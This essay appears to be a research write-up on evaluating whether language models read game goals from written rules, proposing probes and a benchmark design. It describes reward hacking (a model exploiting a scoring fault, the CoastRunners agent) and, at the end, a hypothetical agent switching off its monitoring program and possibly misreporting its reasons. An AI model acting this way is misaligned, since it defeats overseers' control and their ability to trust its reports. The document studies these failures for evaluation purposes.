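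More games won't necessarily settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved this for attempts to infer what people want from what they do. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward the person wants and the planner p turns that reward into behaviour, including any mistakes. Write −p for a planner that treats every reward as its opposite. Then

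$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

In tic-tac-toe, a player who wants to win and chooses the best moves behaves exactly like one who wants to lose and always chooses the worst moves for losing. An observer can't tell them apart, however many games they play. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the second player takes hardly any longer to describe than the first.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to assume something about how the person plans. Researchers who test models have an advantage, because they can measure a model's skill separately, for example in a game whose goal it clearly understands, and can also ask it questions. Answers are behaviour too, so a contrived enough explanation could also fit them, but a player that wants to lose, chooses the moves that serve that aim worst, and also misdescribes the goal in a way that matches its play isn't a serious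 possibility.

### Missed wins and misquoted goals

Some early tests of language models did look at individual mistakes. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GTBENCH*, had models play ten games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Nim, and examined 157 of GPT-4's turns by hand. They sorted its errors into five categories:

| Category | Meaning | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | The plan is sensible but the move doesn't carry it out | 45.10% |
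| Endgame misdetection | The model misses an immediate win or loss | 33.33% |
| Overconfidence | The model overlooks a risk while chasing a reward | 15.69% |
| Misinterpretation | The model misreads the position | 9.80% |
| Calculation error | The model gets the arithmetic wrong | 9.80% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some errors belong to two categories. They exactly match counts of 23, 17, 8, 5 and 5 out of 51.

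None of the categories covers a misread goal. If GPT-4 had misread one, the mistake would probably have been counted as endgame misdetection, along with cases where it had the goal right but missed the winning move. *Who is a Better Player* (2025) has a similarly ambiguous example, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash passed up an immediate win in tic-tac-toe. The move alone doesn't show whether Gemini misread the goal or overlooked the win, though an oversight is far more likely in such a familiar game.

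In NegotiationArena, another test, models had to write down their goal in every message, so researchers could see a misread goal directly. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which a seller has an object that cost 40 units of play money to make, and a buyer is willing to pay up to 60. The seller should get the highest price it can. In 20% of its buying and selling games, GPT-3.5 wrote that its goal was to sell for 40, so it had mistaken the production cost for the target price.

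The prices wouldn't have shown this. When GPT-4 was the buyer, it bargained the average price across sellers down to 41, so sellers with the right goal must often have settled for about 40 too.

Bianchi and colleagues also found that models had trouble understanding that the game ends when a player accepts an offer. In GDL terms this is a mistake about `terminal`, not `goal`, but it can harm play just as much. A seller who thinks bargaining continues after an acceptance might accept a poor offer in the hope of improving it later.

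### A win condition that changes during play

In the puzzle game Baba Is You, the rules are sentences made of word blocks on the board. If the blocks read FLAG IS WIN, the player wins by touching the flag. The player can cancel that rule by pushing one of its blocks away, and can build a new one. A player who controls the character Baba wins immediately by forming BABA IS WIN. A player who read the goal correctly at the start can therefore be wrong about it a few moves later.

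van Wetten, Plaat and van Duijn (2025), in *Baba is LLM*, gave six models 14 levels of a simplified version. They marked four parts of each answer separately: the description of the level, the statement of the problem, the proposed solution and the list of actions. Two versions of the open model OLMo often took the word WIN for the object they had to reach, which is a misread goal. GPT-4o usually described the problem correctly and proposed reasonable solutions, but its actions often didn't match them. Counting only solved levels would have put both failures in the same column.

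Part of the trouble was reading the board, which the models received as a grid of characters. The smaller models often failed to recognise the objects and words on it, and a model can't read the goal if it can't find the words FLAG IS WIN.

### Four probes

The marking scheme for Baba Is You suggests a more general approach, which is to test the steps between reading a goal and winning a game one at a time. Each of the following four probes requires everything the one before it does, and something more:

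| Probe | Example in misère tic-tac-toe | What passing this probe and failing the next suggests |
|---|---|---|
| State the win condition | "What happens to a player who completes a line?" | The model can repeat the rule but can't apply it to a board, or can't read the board |
| Label finished positions | "Who won this game?" | The model can judge an ending but doesn't use the goal when it chooses a move |
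| Choose a move when one move decides the game | Two crosses in a row, the third cell free, X to move | The goal guides the model's moves, but it can't plan far enough ahead |
| Play whole games | A match against a competent opponent | |

A model can also fail an early probe and pass a later one. It might play well because it recognises the game from training data, or because it understood the rule but explained it clumsily.

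Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) found in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that language models often misapply concepts they can define, whereas people who can state a rule can usually apply it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as a slant rhyme or the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of the definitions were right. The models then had to decide whether given examples fitted the concepts they had defined correctly. More than a quarter of these answers were wrong, an error rate 0.55 times what guessing would produce.

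Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will both define haiku wrongly and write them wrongly. A model's misunderstandings may not be so consistent. The study didn't test win conditions, and its models are now old, but its argument is a good reason to use more than one probe.

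A model can also judge its options correctly and then choose the wrong one. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), a model repeatedly chose among options with unknown payoffs. Before each choice, it had to calculate a value for every option from its average payoff and a bonus for options it had rarely tried, much as MCTS does. The model's written calculation pointed to the right option in 89% of cases, but its actual choices, which the study scored separately, often didn't follow from the calculations. Researchers call this the knowing-doing gap.

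*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) showed with Chinese chess that the last step is the hardest. It tested 12 models on 119 endgame positions in which the player to move can force checkmate, with a strong engine defending. The models found the engine's preferred first move in 26.1% of trials, compared with 3.3% for random choice, but won only 13.9% of the trials in which they found it. Across all its trials, Gemini 3.1 Pro found the move 45.1% of the time and won 22.1% of the time.

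These positions differ slightly from the third probe because the first move never ends the game. But the goal was always checkmate, and the win rate fell from 11.1% when mate was five moves away, counting both sides' moves, to 1.8% when it was eleven away. A misread goal wouldn't produce that decline. Gemini also won 46 of the positions at least once in three attempts but only seven of them all three times, and a player with the wrong goal shouldn't win that often by accident. The models evidently read the goal correctly but played too weakly to reach it reliably.

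### What labelling errors look like

Labelling is the most informative of the four probes for the effort it takes, because different misreadings produce different patterns of errors. Tic-tac-toe has 958 different finished positions. X has won in 626 of them, O has won in 316, and 16 are draws. Misère rules turn every win into a loss, so a player who keeps the ordinary goal will mislabel all 942 won positions and get only the 16 draws right.

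Less drastic misreadings affect fewer positions:

| Actual rules | What the player believes | Positions mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Misère | A completed line wins | 942 |
| Ordinary | Diagonals don't count | 267 |
| Ordinary | A full board is always a draw | 62 |

The winner has a diagonal but no row or column in 267 positions, and X completes a line with the ninth mark in 62.

A score of 16 out of 958 is less than 2%, while a player who guessed between X and O would get nearly half right. Only a player who reads the boards very well can be wrong so consistently. A model that has trouble reading the boards makes scattered errors, and a question about the board alone, such as whether the crosses form a line, will reveal that trouble. Alam's tests with finished boards included such a question for this reason.

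### Inferring a goal from moves

Sometimes researchers have only the moves. They can then ask how probable each move would be under each possible goal. Suppose X has marked the first two cells of the top row and O has marked two cells elsewhere. The third cell of the row is one of the five still free, and no other cell would give X a line. Let goal A be that a completed line wins, and goal B that it loses. After moves m₁ to mₙ, the odds between the two goals are

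$$\frac{P(A\mid m_1,\dots,m_n)}{P(B\mid m_1,\dots,m_n)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(m_i\mid A)}{P(m_i\mid B)}$$

If a player completes the line with probability 0.95 under goal A, where a completed line wins, and 0.05 under goal B, one such move multiplies the odds of A over B by 19. Two such moves in different games multiply them by 361. If both goals seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds are now 361 to 1 that the player thinks the goal is A.

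This is strong evidence from two moves, but it depends on the assumptions. If the player is careless enough that the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, two moves give odds of only 2.25 to 1. With the original probabilities, if one player in a hundred misreads the rule, the odds start at 1 to 99 and end at about 3.6 to 1. The comparison also leaves out a player with no goal. A player who picks one of the five free cells at random completes the line with probability 0.2, so two completed lines favour goal A over random play by only about 23 to 1. The moves must also provide separate evidence. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, repeating the prompt adds no evidence.

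Repeating a test is useful when a model's answers vary between attempts. In *Guessing Without Momentum*, Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) took four points from failed plays of ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle games without written rules, and let the same model continue ten times from each. Without any help, it completed the level in 19 of the 40 continuations, so a single failure would have been poor evidence that it didn't know what to do.

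In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used a more general form of the same calculation. For agents that learn by trial and error, they compared how well the behaviour fits the pursuit of some goal with how well it fits a fixed habit. They trained one agent on levels of the video game CoinRun where a coin always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had kept its ability but was pursuing the wrong goal. If it had died or got stuck, that would have shown a failure of ability instead.

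The CoinRun agent learned its wrong goal in training and had no written rules to misread, but the same criterion applies to games with written rules. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) makes the criterion explicit by counting a failure as pursuit of the wrong goal only if the system could have achieved the intended one. Even when a failure meets this criterion, several wrong goals may fit the behaviour. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level or just moving right, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour the latter.

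*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that better planning can make the pursuit of a wrong goal worse. This suggests another test, giving a model more time to think. If its win rate rises, the problem was probably weak play, whereas a model that has reversed the goal should lose more reliably.

To judge whether a system could have done better, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured the necessary skills separately. In one task, a model builds the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks, using a measuring tool that gives slightly different results each time. The researchers tested how accurately the model estimates a block's height when that is its only job, and calculated how tall its towers would be if it always measured that well. Their score is

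$$GD=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{random result}}{\text{result with full use of its skills}-\text{random result}}$$

A model can score 1 with mediocre towers if those are the best it can build. Most models scored below 1, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was only part of the task. So a model can know the goal and still not use its full ability. The same approach would work for misère tic-tac-toe. If a model completes an available line 95% of the time in the ordinary game, researchers have a measured value for one of the probabilities above.

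### Knowing the goal and pursuing something else

A system can also state the goal correctly but pursue a different one. Suppose the software for misère tic-tac-toe mistakenly awards the win to anyone who tries to mark a cell outside the board. If a model's output states that a completed line loses and labels every finished position correctly, but the model then tries to mark row 4, column 4, it is exploiting the scoring fault rather than misreading the goal.

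The probes can distinguish a model that exploits a software fault from one that misread the rule or plays weakly. A model that misread the rule mislabels the boards, while a weak player labels them correctly but blunders whether or not the software has the fault. A model that exploits the fault should go back to avoiding lines once someone repairs it. Researchers can also ask the model who has won a given position under the rules and whom the software will declare the winner. A model that deliberately exploits the fault can give different answers.

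Whether marking row 4 counts as disregard also depends on the instructions. It does only if the model was told to win under the rules. A model told to get the highest score by any means is following its instructions when it marks row 4.

Armstrong and Mindermann cite a well-known scoring flaw in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. An agent trained by trial and error found that it could get a high score by crashing round in circles, so it didn't finish the course. This shows how a flawed score can replace the intended goal, but the agent had no written rule to understand or ignore, because it learned from the score alone.

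Examples from language models are less clear. In one of NegotiationArena's trading games, the players had to maximise their total resources. GPT-4 often said that it wanted to diversify and offered ten units of X for three of Y. A player who began with 25 X and 5 Y would go from 30 units to 23. GPT-4 may have read "total resources" as a balanced collection, or it may have understood the goal and followed a habit from ordinary investment advice. Asking GPT-4 whether 23 units are better than 30 would have helped to show which explanation was right.

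### Whether a stated goal predicts the moves

GPT-3.5's "sell for 40" is useful evidence of a misread goal because it is a specific error that nobody would expect from a player who understood the goal. A correct statement is weaker evidence of understanding, since a model can copy the rule from the prompt.

Statements about strategy have the same weakness. *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026) describes agents that write down sound principles, such as keeping many moves available, but don't apply them when choosing a move. One agent correctly diagnosed its problem in its notes and still lost 11 to 25.

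A stated goal becomes more convincing if it predicts moves in positions where other goals would lead to different moves. Success in positions that don't separate the goals adds little. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, the player must turn a key until it matches a figure and then walk to the goal. In one play, the model wrongly thought it had collected the tile that turns the key. It walked to the goal and completed the level anyway, because the key happened to match. Both the wrong account and the right one predicted the goal would open, so completing the level didn't show which one the model held. In two other plays, the model thought matching the key was enough to complete the level, and its extra turns exposed the mistake. It turned the key five times in one play and nine times in the other, when a single turn was needed.

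Moves can also suggest that a player has the wrong goal when it doesn't. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B walk through small mazes to a marked square. Some mazes contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model reached the square in 98.9% of these mazes, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. Someone who saw only those moves might conclude that the rules rewarded collecting keys. The key probably distracted the model because keys usually matter in such games.

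Arghal and colleagues therefore also trained small programs to read the model's internal activity, and these could recover roughly where the model placed itself and the goal square. This evidence about the goal does not depend on what the model writes or how it moves. But a square's location is much simpler than a win condition. Decoding the location shows where the model is trying to go, while in misère tic-tac-toe one would need to decode whether the model treats completing a line of three as a win or a loss.

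## Designing an evaluation suite for reading goals from rules

The studies so far have used different games, models and scores, so nobody can combine their results into a measure of how well a model reads goals. The design proposed below draws on their successes and mistakes, but nobody has built it yet. It needs games whose results a computer can work out exactly, several wordings of each game's rules, and questions about positions where misreading the goal leads to a wrong answer.

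### Games that differ only in who wins

Researchers could start with existing GDL games. Świechowski and colleagues collected 86 from public repositories, and a simulator can supply the right answers for each. The researchers would add new games, since models can't have seen them in training. They would then edit both the existing and the new games to make pairs with the same moves but different win conditions.

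A card game invented for this example shows what such pairs look like. Eight cards numbered 1 to 8 lie face up. Two players take turns picking a card until each has four. The cards add up to 36, and there are 70 ways to divide them between the players. The table shows three pairs of win conditions and how many of the 70 divisions have a different result under the two rules:

| Pair | One rule | The other rule | Different results |
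|---|---|---|---|
| Misère | The higher total wins; equal totals are a draw | The higher total loses; equal totals are a draw | 62 |
| Threshold | A player with at least 20 points wins; otherwise a draw | A player with at least 21 points wins; otherwise a draw | 14 |
| Tie-break | The higher total wins; if equal, the player with the 8 wins | The higher total wins; if equal, the player with the 1 wins | 2 |

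The tie-break rules disagree only when one player has 1, 4, 6 and 7 and the other has 2, 3, 5 and 8. Both hands are then worth 18, and the 1 and the 8 are in different hands. In every other tie, the same player holds both cards.

The tester shows a model the same finished game under two different end rules, asks for the result under each, and gives credit only if both answers are right. When the results differ, a model that ignores the end rule gives the same answer twice and gets no credit. A model that guesses at random between the two results gets credit a quarter of the time.

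The suite also needs control pairs, in which the rule change leaves the goal the same. *A duality of misère games and play with a pass* (Suetsugu, 2026) describes a suitable change, in which the players share a single pass that nobody can use once the game has ended. If a model does as badly after this change as after a reversed goal, it probably has trouble with altered rules in general.

In the card game, reversing the goal also reverses the obvious strategy, from taking high cards to taking low ones. But according to the survey *Restricted developments in partizan misère game theory* (2016), good strategies for normal play are generally neither the same nor reversed in misère play. Researchers therefore have to compute the best moves separately for each game in a pair.

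Software can catch some editing mistakes. *Repairing General Game Descriptions (extended version)* (2025) lists conditions for valid GDL, for example that `init` and `next` appear only in the conclusions of rules. It also defines a form of well-formedness that limits the number of moves in a game. The competition's test of weak winnability would catch other mistakes, such as a threshold of 27 in the card game, where the best possible hand is worth 26.

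### Five wordings of one rule

Each game needs an original wording and four others. For the tie-break rule that favours the 8, they might be:

| Wording | End rule |
|---|---|
| Original | The player with the higher total wins. If the totals are equal, the player who holds the 8 wins. |
| Renamed | The player with the higher vorn wins. If the vorns are equal, the player who holds the 8 wins. |
| Retold | The porter with the heavier load wins. If the loads weigh the same, the porter with the 8-kilo crate wins. |
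| Paraphrased | Whoever has fewer points loses. A tie goes to the player with the highest card. |
| Translated | Wer die höhere Summe hat, gewinnt. Bei Gleichstand gewinnt, wer die 8 hat. |

A player's vorn is defined elsewhere in the renamed text as the sum of their cards. In the retelling, two porters divide eight crates weighing 1 to 8 kilos. The story is deliberately awkward because most porters would rather have the lighter load.

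Each reworded version of the rules should differ from the original in only one way. If a model fails on a German version about porters, evaluators can't tell whether the language or the story caused the failure. Alam's results with invented tags suggest adding a version that replaces "wins" and "loses" with neutral labels.

### Checking that the wordings agree

Before any model receives a wording, two people who don't know the original should each read it and write a function that gives the result of a finished game. A computer then runs both functions on all 70 divisions of the cards and compares their results with those of the formal version.

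If the two readers and the formal version all agree, the wording goes into the main set. If the readers agree with each other but not with the formal version, the writer or translator has changed the game and needs to correct the text. If the readers disagree, the text is probably ambiguous.

Suppose a writer shortens the tie-break to "If the totals are equal, the player with the last card wins." One reader takes "the last card" to mean the last one picked, which always goes to the player who moves second. The other takes it to mean the last in numerical order, the 8. Their functions disagree on four of the 70 divisions of the cards, the ties in which the player who moved first holds the 8.

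Comparing results is enough only when the moves haven't changed. *The Ludii Game Description Language is Universal* uses a stricter standard, under which every possible course of play in one game must correspond to exactly one in the other. A retelling has to meet this standard because it also rewrites the moves. Readers of the retelling therefore have to formalize the whole game, including when it ends, and the researchers need a list that matches each crate to a card.

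In the AI GameStore project, Ying and colleagues had three people rate each game independently and then discuss their disagreements. Discussion is a sensible way to settle ratings, but when readers are identifying a goal from written rules, it could hide an ambiguity in the text. If two careful readers agree only after talking, the text wasn't clear, so their first answers should count.

Two readers can also make the same mistake, for example by assuming that equal scores are always a draw. The rule texts should therefore state the result of every possible ending, even where it seems obvious.

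### When asking is the right answer

The suite should also include ambiguous texts, in a separate set where a model may ask one question before it answers. For the "last card" rule, the model gets credit for asking whether this means the last card picked or the highest number. It gets none for a general request to clarify the rules, because the reply might not settle the ties. A model should lose credit for asking about a clear text, since otherwise it could do well by always asking.

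The model should ask what "last card" means only when shown one of the four disputed ties. If the totals are 20 and 16, both readings give the same winner, so it can answer without asking. If the test doesn't allow questions, either reading should count as correct, as long as the model applies the same one to all four ties.

### Choosing positions from rare endings

Random games are a poor source of test positions because they can miss a rare rule. Strong play can miss other rules. The table shows how often a game ends in a division that separates the two rules of a pair:

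| Pair | Both players pick at random | Both always take the highest card |
|---|---|---|
| Misère | 88.6% | 100% |
| Threshold | 20.0% | 100% |
| Tie-break | 2.9% | 0% |

Players who always take the highest card finish with 20 and 16 points, so they never need the tie-break. Random players sometimes need it, but there is a 31% chance that 40 random games include neither of the two divisions for which the two versions of the rule give different results. A computer can find both immediately by applying the two versions to all 70 divisions. In larger games, researchers would have to search for such endings, for instance by steering simulated players towards them.

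Aguilar Martín found that adding a single well-chosen game to a test can expose errors that random games miss. For a small game with hidden information, he built a program that misjudged which hidden positions were possible. It passed all 8,156 checks in a test based on random games, yet lost every match. He then replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game played by a competent player. This time the program failed four of 8,190 checks, and the test rejected it.

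The suite should combine positions from random play, positions from strong play, and endings chosen because two rules give different results for them. Researchers should report results for each group separately. Otherwise, a model that misreads the tie-break could label 68 of the 70 divisions correctly and score 97%.

### What to score

The basic score is accuracy at reading the goal, the share of finished games for which a model gives the right result. The table shows what a model might score on the tie-break rule that favours the 8. The results are invented:

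| Wording | Correct out of 70 |
|---|---|
| Original | 70 |
| Renamed | 70 |
| Retold | 8 |
| Paraphrased | 70 |
| Translated | 62 |

The model read three texts perfectly and two wrongly. In the retelling, it got only the ties right, so it must have thought that the lighter load wins. In German, it called all eight ties a draw, so it overlooked the tie-break. The average of 80% wrongly suggests that the model usually understands the rule and makes occasional mistakes. The score for the worst wording (here 11%) and the spread between the best and worst wordings (here 89 percentage points) make the problem visible.

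Both scores are unreliable if each wording is tested with only a few questions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the wording. With five wordings and ten questions on each, it would by chance score an average of about 99% on its best wording and 78% on its worst. With 70 questions per wording, the expected spread falls to about 8 points. Researchers can measure how much spread chance produces by testing the same wording several times with different positions.

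The fourth score measures the gap between the stated goal and the enacted goal, which is the one the model's moves serve. It requires positions where one easy choice decides the game. Suppose the model holds 8, 5 and 3, its opponent holds 7, 6 and 2, and the 1 and 4 are left. If the model takes the 4, it finishes with 20 points to its opponent's 16, and if it takes the 1, it finishes with 17 to 19. It should take the 4 if the higher total wins and the 1 if the higher total loses.

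The tester asks the model for the result of each of the two endings and then for a move. If a model labels 96% of such endings correctly but chooses the right move only 81% of the time, poor planning can hardly explain the 15-point gap, because the opponent has no choices left to make.

Observing moves can't replace asking about finished games, because a player who has misread the tie-break may never make a move that reveals the mistake. In the card game, the tie-breaks give different results for only two divisions of the cards. Those divisions have no card in common, so no final choice offers a player both.

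### How many games are needed

To find out whether rewording matters, researchers can compare the original and one reworded text for each game. A model passes a text if it gets all the selected positions right. Games where it passes both texts or fails both don't help to show whether rewording makes a difference. Suppose it fails only the reworded text in 8% of pairs and only the original in 3%. The number of pairs required is

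$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.08+0.03}+0.84\sqrt{0.08+0.03-0.05^2}\right)^2}{0.05^2}\approx 343$$

The 0.05 is the difference between 8% and 3%. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%. If rewording had no effect, the test would wrongly report an effect in 5% of studies. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, so the test would detect a real difference of this size in four out of five studies. In a typical study, the system would fail about 27 games only when they were reworded and about 10 only in their original wording.

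The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, which they wouldn't be if researchers made 345 pairs by rewording each of 69 games in five ways. All five pairs for a game share the same original, so one misreading of that text affects all of them. A complicated end rule is also likely to cause trouble in every wording.

If m pairs from the same game have a correlation of ρ, they carry as much information as m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent pairs. With five pairs per game and a correlation of 0.5, the 345 pairs are equivalent to 115 independent pairs, and the power falls to about 36%. Aguilar Martín counted each batch of games as a single observation for the same reason. His estimate of how much the missing tie-break lowered the win rate was 0.131 with five batches and settled at 0.091 with 20.

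Researchers can still use several wordings of each game if they analyze each kind of rewording separately. Each game then contributes one pair to the renaming test, one to the translation test, and so on. Running four tests raises the chance of a false positive, so each test needs a stricter significance level of 1.25%, which increases the number of games needed to 488.

Even if all 86 GDL games and all 126 games in gg-bench prove suitable, they make only 212 of the 488 needed. Verma and colleagues paid $1,162 to generate the games for gg-bench, or about $9 for each one that passed their filters. At that price, the remaining 276 would cost about $2,500. Checking the texts would cost far more. With two readers for each of five wordings per game, the readers would have to write 4,880 functions. At 15 minutes each, that is 1,220 hours of work, not counting the paired games with changed goals.

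### Software that already exists

Researchers could build part of the suite on OpenSpiel, a library of games for C++ and Python that supports games with chance, simultaneous moves and cooperation. Rada and Lisý describe two useful additions in version 2.0, released in 2026. The library now stores positions and moves in JSON, a text format that programs can read easily, and it can calculate the value of every move in small two-player games without chance or hidden information. Researchers could use those values to find the positions where one move decides the result.

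Rada and Lisý's software, PlyBench, works with OpenSpiel's games. It presents positions in ordinary language and can swap in a retold version without changing the underlying game. It also runs many matches at once, switches sides and scores each move. *Game Reasoning Arena* (2025) likewise lets language models play OpenSpiel games by sending them the position and legal moves as text. For games written in GDL, researchers could use Świechowski and colleagues' published code. They would still have to add the questions about finished games and the comparison of the readers' functions.

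### What a model may already know

A model may have seen the games or the test itself during training. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), whose *GENSTRAT* system generates new two-player betting games on demand, point out that fixed collections are hard to keep free of such contamination. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, likewise want benchmarks to keep producing new games, because games do not stay novel. One method they suggest is changing the objective of an existing game. The AI GameStore team released only 10% of its games and kept the rest as a private test set. The proposed suite could do the same and replace its private games regularly.

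Researchers can also ask a model what it knows about a game. Aguilar Martín asked GPT-5.4 to give the board, pieces, movements, win condition and starting position of his chess variant, or to say that it didn't know. The model said it didn't know any of them, but in the same session it gave a complete account of Kuhn poker, a simple card game.

A model's statement that it doesn't know a game is reassuring but not conclusive, because it can still have wrong expectations about the game. When Aguilar Martín asked about Trike, a little-known board game, the model also said it didn't know the rules. But when he asked for a program without supplying the rules, it made some up and got them wrong in all five attempts.

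The pairs can help detect when a model relies on memory, because it should then do well on the familiar rule and badly on the changed one. This doesn't work if the model has memorized both rules, which is likely for misère Nim, so the suite also needs less famous changes, such as the tie-break in the card game.

### When strong models get nearly everything right

The strongest models' results on Nim and tic-tac-toe suggest that the simplest games may already be too easy. Differences become harder to detect as failures become rarer. If a model fails only the reworded text in 1% of pairs and only the original in 0.4%, researchers need about 3,050 independent pairs instead of 343.

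Designers could make the goals harder to read without making the games harder to play. For example, the card game could add a rule that a player who holds both the 1 and the 8 counts neither. A computer can still check all 70 divisions of the cards, but the reader has to combine more conditions. Świechowski and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse in games where the rules for updating the state relied on many layers of definitions (a correlation of −0.53). Gemini 2.5 Flash was more sensitive to the number of such rules (−0.60). These results don't concern goals, but they suggest varying the depth and length of the end rule separately.

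A perfect score would still be useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a model. If the model makes no mistakes in 343 independent games, we can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate on games of that kind is below 0.9%.

### When the text is wrong and the model gets the blame

The suite is designed to detect a difference of 5 percentage points. If 5% of the translations accidentally changed the goal, a model that read every text perfectly would appear to have a translation problem of that size. Even rare faults, like the reversed goal sentence in the Arabic and Chinese prisoner's dilemma prompts, are therefore a serious risk.

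This is the main reason for the expensive check by two readers, who must work directly from the translation because a reader who has seen the English text may unconsciously correct the mistake. Native speakers should also answer the same questions as the models. If most of them give the same "wrong" answer, the text is probably at fault. After the test, researchers should recheck every text on which several good models gave the same unexpected answer, and a random sample of the others, since a fault can also make a model's mistake look correct.

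### From rules of a game to instructions at work

The most serious objection is that goals outside games are rarely this clear. Google DeepMind (2026), describing an agent that follows instructions in video games, writes that "the real world doesn't come with scores and rule books". Someone who asks an agent to tidy up a database usually doesn't list everything it must leave alone.

Suppose the agent finds that a program monitoring its actions slows down the work. The agent might take the request to tidy up as permission to switch the program off, although the person who asked never considered that.

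The card game can't reproduce this kind of failure because its rules state separately what players may do and what they should aim for, and the software rejects illegal moves. People giving instructions at work often state only the aim and expect the agent to know the limits. A high score on the suite would therefore not show that an agent respects unstated limits. A low score would be more informative, because an agent that misreads explicit rules can't be relied on to interpret vaguer ones.

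Parts of the method could still work for such instructions. Researchers could show an agent several finished pieces of work and ask which ones did what the instruction required and stayed within what it allowed. No formal version could supply the answers, so people who give such instructions would have to label the examples independently. Their answer would be the standard when they agree, and the agent should ask for clarification when they don't.

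The same questions could help explain why an agent switched off its monitoring. If the agent says the request to tidy up allows this, it has probably misread the instruction. If it says the request doesn't allow this but switches the monitoring off anyway, misreading is less likely to be the cause. Researchers should ask in a separate session before the task begins, because afterwards the agent might misreport what it thought it was allowed to do.
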